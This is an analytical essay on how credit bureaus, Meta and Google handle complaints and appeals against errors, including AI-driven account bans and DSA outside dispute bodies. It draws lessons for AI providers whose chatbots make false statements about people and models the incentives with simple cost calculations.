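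A fairer test would compare how the three bureaus responded to the same person about the same error. ProPublica found one such case, in which a Texan complained of a fraudulent account. Equifax granted relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not. A study of thousands of such complaints could separate the effect of the bureaus' conduct from that of the quality of the complaints they receive.

### The earlier swing

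Relief had fallen sharply once before, while the CFPB was fully operating. The CFPB reported in January 2022 that the three bureaus had together granted relief in nearly 25 percent of "covered" complaints in 2019 and under 2 percent in 2021. Covered complaints come from people who allege an error and say they have already disputed it, so these percentages are not directly comparable with ProPublica's. The bureaus had mostly switched to returning complaints without addressing them, and credit reports can hardly have become accurate enough in two years to explain the drop.

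According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three credit bureaus began to address most complaints in 2022. ProPublica links this change to the agency's critical report and to guidance it issued that year. Relief rates eventually rose to about ten times their 2020 level. The bureaus had argued then too that third parties were flooding the system, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that their methods for spotting third parties also caught legitimate complaints.

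This recovery supports the case for regulatory pressure better than the 2025 figures do, because all three bureaus improved after the agency criticised them. The collapse before the recovery suggests that a regulator has little effect unless it examines how firms close complaints.

A deadline alone does not protect complainants. In 2025 companies answered 99.9 percent of the credit reporting complaints they received, nearly always on time. Experian had since early 2023 taken almost the full 60 days that the rules allow, and it met the deadline in the year it recorded almost no relief for complainants.

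### Senators, warning screens and lawsuits

In spring 2026 Elizabeth Warren and three other senators asked Experian and TransUnion to explain the declines, and asked Equifax to describe how it handled complaints. They requested answers by 14 May, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026).

The CFPB meanwhile made it harder to complain. On 4 February it added notices telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they had first disputed the error with the bureau, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The bureaus' trade association, which had asked for changes of this kind, said they were needed to stop misuse of the system. In June the CFPB said it was considering a way for bureaus to send back complaints from people who had not disputed the error first.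 In a letter prompted by that month's changes, the Office of Senator Andy Kim (2026) accused the agency of eroding its complaint programme.

A rule that let credit bureaus reject complaints for lack of an earlier dispute would depend on the bureaus' dispute records, which look unreliable. About 90 percent of people who complain to the CFPB about the three bureaus say they have already disputed the error. In the CFPB's December 2025 data, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian usually confirmed earlier disputes at a higher rate than complainants reported them. Under such a rule, a bureau that keeps poor records could reject more complaints.

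Later figures will be harder to interpret. The CFPB has issued a manual with standard definitions of relief, which should make the bureaus' figures easier to compare but may shift their reported relief rates even if their conduct stays the same. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaints in people's own words, as ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reported, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell a genuine complaint from a credit repair firm's template.

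According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, a judge refused in October 2025 to dismiss the revised claims in the Experian lawsuit and struck out some of the company's defences in January 2026. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when the agency last updated its account.

Private lawsuits could replace some of the lost enforcement. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer lawsuits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes. Experian's relief rate still fell that year, although lawsuits may take years to change a firm's practices.

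Private suits also work better against errors that affect many people in the same way, because those people can sue together. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million over a coding error that had given lenders wrong credit scores for many people during three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. The error in Sheppard's case concerned one marriage and one loan, and she had to sue on her own.

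### What carries over to AI providers

People whom AI systems describe are in much the same position as Sheppard. They do not buy the product, cannot opt out of it, and cost the provider money when they complain. Credit reporting suggests that a right to complain will not by itself make a firm investigate, even when the law requires an investigation and serious errors affect millions of people.

Credit bureaus tend to check a disputed entry by asking the source that supplied it, and AI providers could make a similar mistake. A provider that checked a complaint like Ashley MacIsaac's only against the cited articles would wrongly conclude that he had been convicted, because the articles were about another man.

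A bureau's correction is easier to verify than an AI provider's. A person can order a credit report, point to an error and later check whether the bureau has removed it. A chatbot may make a false statement only to other people, and word it differently each time. American law also gives people no general right to make an AI provider investigate a false statement, so there is less reason to expect a provider to investigate. But AI providers have more to lose if their errors become known, because a searcher who stops trusting one chatbot can try another, while lenders have to use credit reports.

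AI providers may also receive fewer false complaints than credit bureaus do. Removing an accurate record of a default from a credit report can save a borrower thousands of dollars, which is why people pay credit repair firms. Most people would gain less from removing a true sentence from a chatbot's answer, although someone with a criminal conviction might gain a great deal. If a law gave complainants money or an automatic right to deletion, similar firms would probably appear.

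Nobody publishes relief rates for AI providers. ProPublica could detect the fall in Experian's relief rate only because a federal agency had collected every bureau's responses in one place. A regulator that wanted similar records from AI providers would have to define relief before collecting them and check a sample of closed complaints against the evidence. Otherwise a provider could raise its rate by deleting true statements, or save money by rejecting valid complaints.

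## Evidence from content moderation

Lenders lose more when a credit report omits a real debt than when it includes a false one, which gives credit bureaus a reason to match records loosely. Social media platforms face a similar imbalance when their software flags a user for suspected sharing of child abuse material. A platform that bans an innocent user loses the profit from one account, whereas missing real material may expose children to further harm and the company to prosecution, lawsuits and bad press.

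American law increases the imbalance. Online services must report apparent child abuse material they find to a national clearing house, and can be fined if they knowingly fail to. They face no comparable penalty for falsely accusing a user in good faith, and American courts have generally dismissed lawsuits over closed accounts.

### Banning on suspicion

Suppose a platform's software estimates a probability p that an account is sharing such material. Leaving a guilty account open costs the firm M, and closing an innocent one costs it F. The firm does best to close the account when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, or

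p > F/(F + M).

Suppose banning an innocent user costs the firm $500 in lost profit (F), and failing to ban a guilty one costs it $9,500 in expected fines, lawsuits and lost advertising (M). The firm will then ban anyone who is at least 5 percent likely to be guilty, even though 19 out of 20 users at that threshold are innocent. If a false accusation also costs the user $20,000 and a guilty account does $100,000 of harm, the best threshold for society would be about 17 percent, so the firm bans people too readily.

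But if a guilty account does $390,000 of harm, society would want the same 5 percent threshold as the firm, and many people would put the harm from child abuse higher. The imbalance explains why a firm tolerates false accusations, but it doesn't show that the firm should wait for stronger evidence before closing an account. The case for reviewing appeals carefully is stronger, because the account can stay closed during the review.

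A platform's caution depends on what it stands to lose, which may have little to do with how serious a violation is. Fraudulent advertisers, for example, bring in revenue. Horwitz and Tham found internal documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, weighed the costs of cracking down harder on scams.

Meta can also be slow to act when a missed violation has only one victim. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the panel Meta set up to review its moderation, concerns an Instagram user who twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After the employees' first request, Meta removed a different post.

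### Accounts restored after a reporter asked

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, and more than 500 wrote to the BBC. Many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a 21-year-old Texan who wants to work in juvenile justice lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Nobody told her which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether the software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photo of them wearing bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

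Instagram banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, on the same ground in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the ban. In late July Instagram restored his account and apologised, but it banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his experience. Facebook also banned him for two days. He feared the police would come to his door.

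Journalists elsewhere found similar cases. In California, Meta closed the accounts of a children's gym, its owner and the owner's dog, and restored them only after a television station intervened (ABC7 News, *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, 2025). Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, described four more people in the Chicago area, one of whom lost access to a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

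*What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (The New York Times, July 2026) added several cases. A summary of that reporting, *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026), describes Camille Hanson, who teaches English from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts hacked and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

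These cases show that Meta could sometimes correct within hours a mistake that its ordinary appeals process had missed. They cannot show how often Meta bans innocent people, because guilty people complain too and reporters pick the cases that look most unjust.

Giving everyone that kind of review could be affordable. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children. Suppose that 1 percent of those users were innocent, that every innocent user appealed, and that they made up 5 percent of all appeals, as in the earlier fraud example. At that example's costs, reviewing all 127,000 appeals would cost $6.35 million and spare the innocent users $127 million in losses.

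But this calculation is sensitive to reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly restored one guilty account in 100, about 1,200 offenders would return, and the reviews would be worthwhile for society only if each of those accounts did less than about $100,000 of harm. This objection is weaker because some offenders would have opened new accounts anyway, but platforms still have reason to fear a lenient appeals process.

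A help desk also has to guard against thieves, because anyone can claim to own a locked account. The Next Web reports that hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. A help desk that makes it easy for people like Rodney to recover their accounts could also make it easier for hackers to steal accounts.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told the Times that the company's new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that all five bans the newspaper asked about came from older tools. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new tools.

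A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer wrongful bans. If human staff wrongly banned 10,000 people a year, a 13 percent lower error rate would reduce that to 8,700. But AI makes checking cheaper, and if Meta used it to examine twice as many similar accounts, the number would rise to 17,400. The reported figures also don't separate false accusations of child abuse from wrongly deleted jokes, or from violations that the tools missed.

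Roberts's comparison also doesn't explain the rejected appeals. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Meta promised in March 2026 to keep people in the lead on its most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. But The Next Web describes the March announcement as giving AI more power over both bans and appeals.

A later case suggests that the promise was not kept for everyone. In September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal, and only chatbots answered her afterwards. Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but did not say which rule it had broken.

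The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments for its June 2026 decision, and many alleged false accusations of child exploitation. Some banned users had opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support, and Meta then closed that account for evading the ban. The Board cannot hear appeals from such users. It considered one account ban because Meta referred the case.

The Board also criticised the lack of milder penalties. A single serious violation, such as posting child exploitation content, can lead to a permanent ban. For lesser violations, Instagram's only restriction before a permanent ban is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which many people never do. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period. This would block new posts while letting a user who may be innocent keep their photographs and contacts. It would prevent less harm than a ban if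 an offender could still view abusive material.

### The fathers whom Google reported

Google had faced the same problem several years earlier. In February 2021 a Californian father named Mark photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company disabled his account. According to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, he lost his emails, his contacts, pictures of his son's first years and his phone plan. The police investigated for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred.

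The New York Times reported his case in August 2022, along with that of another father who had taken similar pictures. Human moderators had confirmed the software's flag in both cases, as they apparently did in Ryan's. A moderator who sees only the image may not know important context, such as that a doctor asked for it. Moderators may also be reluctant to reverse a flag because wrongly clearing an offender would be so much worse than confirming a false accusation.

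Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts for child abuse material in 2021, and more than that in the first half of 2022. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a blog post with extracts from the Times, describes a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Google rejected her appeal. It restored her account after four months, once the newspaper had asked about it, and by then it had changed its appeals process.

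Neither father got his account back, as the reporter Kashmir Hill confirmed in an update to another blog post, *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Hill added that one father had recovered some of the data Google had given to the police.

Google now says that people review all newly identified child abuse material before the company acts, and that it considers context. It may issue a warning or restrict particular services instead of disabling the whole account. Users can appeal twice and submit more information the second time. These changes address what went wrong for Mark, but there seem to be no published figures on how many wrongly accused parents have won their appeals. Users who lose an account over child abuse material may still be unable to download their data, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*.

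### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more rights than Mark had. A platform must explain its decision and offer a free internal appeal that is not decided by software alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, even if they haven't tried the internal appeal.

Internal appeals correct many decisions. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports European Commission figures that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. The total includes removed posts and reduced visibility, so most cases were less serious than a lost livelihood. It is hard to say how many reversals the Act caused without comparable figures from before it.

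Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. Platforms must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow its rulings.

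Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 10,200 decisions in that year. After reviewing the content, the Centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59 percent. The other 7,378 were default decisions. Including them would raise the users' success rate to 88 percent, but a default decision shows only that the platform sent no content. An earlier count that Tech Policy Press (2025) discussed, in which users won over three-quarters of 1,500 disputes, also combined default decisions with reviewed cases.

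Disputes over account suspensions fare worst. Platforms sent enough material for the Centre to review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible cases. Sometimes they said they could not find the content, and sometimes they sent only the user's short profile biography. Nearly all the other users who received a decision got a default ruling, which the platform could ignore.

Platforms also argue that many bans punish behaviour, not content, and so fall outside the Act. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the dispute bodies, accepts this argument for bans on people who spread malware or hack accounts. It objects that platforms also use the argument when the behaviour consists of posting content, and that this has excluded thousands of cases. One template refusal cited "account integrity and authenticity",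 although Meta has no single policy of that name.

### People accused over child abuse material

Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about child abuse material, so a European whom Instagram bans on that ground cannot get even a default decision from it. The Centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts, which would make someone in Athenia Rodney's position ineligible on both grounds.

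The exclusion comes from the Centre's own scope, not the Act, which lets users dispute any decision that their content is illegal or breaks a platform's terms. The European Commission says users may choose any body certified for their type of dispute and can always go to court. Another body might therefore accept such a case, but there seem to be no figures on how many people have found one.

A private reviewer might also be unable to see the disputed picture. Possessing child abuse images is generally a crime, so a platform may not be able to send the picture to anyone outside the authorities. Sending it would be lawful if it in fact shows two adults in bikini tops, but the platform has already judged it to be child abuse. A reviewer with special legal permission to see such images might solve this problem.

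### What an overturn rate measures

It is tempting to conclude from a 59 percent overturn rate that platforms get most decisions wrong. But people who think a decision was wrong are more likely to dispute it. Let w be the share of all bans that are wrong, A the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, and B the share of rightly banned people who do. If reviewers never err, then

overturn rate = w·A / (w·A + (1 − w)·B).

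Suppose a platform bans a million accounts, 1 percent of them wrongly. If half of the 10,000 innocent users appeal and 1 percent of the guilty do, reviewers will overturn 5,000 of 14,900 appealed bans, or 34 percent. Now suppose a second platform also bans a million accounts, but 10 percent of them wrongly. If half of the innocent users appeal and 11 percent of the guilty do, reviewers will overturn 50,000 of 149,000 appealed bans. The overturn rate is again 34 percent, even though the second platform bans ten times as many innocent people.

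The Centre's average also combines opposite kinds of mistake.

| What the platform did | Decisions after review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the reviewed cases came from people who thought the platform had been too lenient. Campaign groups, which can choose clear violations, brought many of these cases, including over 1,000 from three organisations that focus on hate speech. The 59 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence about false accusations.

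The 35 percent figure for suspensions is more relevant but has a further flaw, because the Centre could review only the cases for which platforms sent the content. If platforms sent content mainly when they were confident of winning, the true share of unjustified bans among the 5,000 disputes would be higher than 35 percent. If they sent whatever was easiest to find, the figure could be too high or too low.

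Checking a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed, would give a fairer measure of the error rate. If an auditor examined 2,000 bans for child exploitation and found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2 percent, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Wrongful bans are easy to sample because the platform has a list of every account it has closed, whereas a random sample of a chatbot's answers would almost never contain a false accusation.

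### Ninety-five euros a case

The platform pays for outside review. An early version of Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* set a fee of €95 per reviewed case for the platform, whatever the outcome, and €5 for the user, refundable if the user won. Users can now submit disputes for free. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, monitors the fees, which may not exceed the Centre's costs (*Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe*, 2025). The Centre started with a grant from a trust that Meta had set up, but the regulator was satisfied that the Centre is independent of Meta.

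The 2,907 reviewed cases would have cost all the platforms together about €276,000 at €95 each. Even if every default decision also cost €95, the total would be under €1 million. Meta alone planned to spend up to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Horwitz and Tham.

In the fraud example, reviews paid for themselves if at least 10 percent of complaints were valid, and an ombudsman's fee of $900 lowered that threshold to 5.3 percent. A €95 fee would lower it only to about 9 percent. The effect would be even smaller in practice, because many users never learn that they can go to an outside body. The ODS Network complains that platforms omit this information or hide it behind several clicks.

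Nobody seems to have isolated the fee's effect on how carefully platforms moderate. There are a few signs that outside review matters in individual cases. TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out a ruling in favour of a suspended Romanian user, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture. YouTube has begun to send content for review, but the share of cases in which platforms do so has stopped rising. The Centre knows of only a handful of rulings that platforms have carried out, out of more than 1,000 in the three organisations' cases.

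Regulators may influence platforms more than the fee does, because they can enforce the duties to give reasons and cooperate. Notebookcheck reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, most commonly about platforms that restricted accounts, content or services without a proper explanation. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them over how platforms explain their decisions and handle internal appeals. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are negotiating what a platform must send the dispute body in each type of case. Until they agree, a platform can avoid review of a suspension by sending nothing, in which case the user wins by default but may stay banned.
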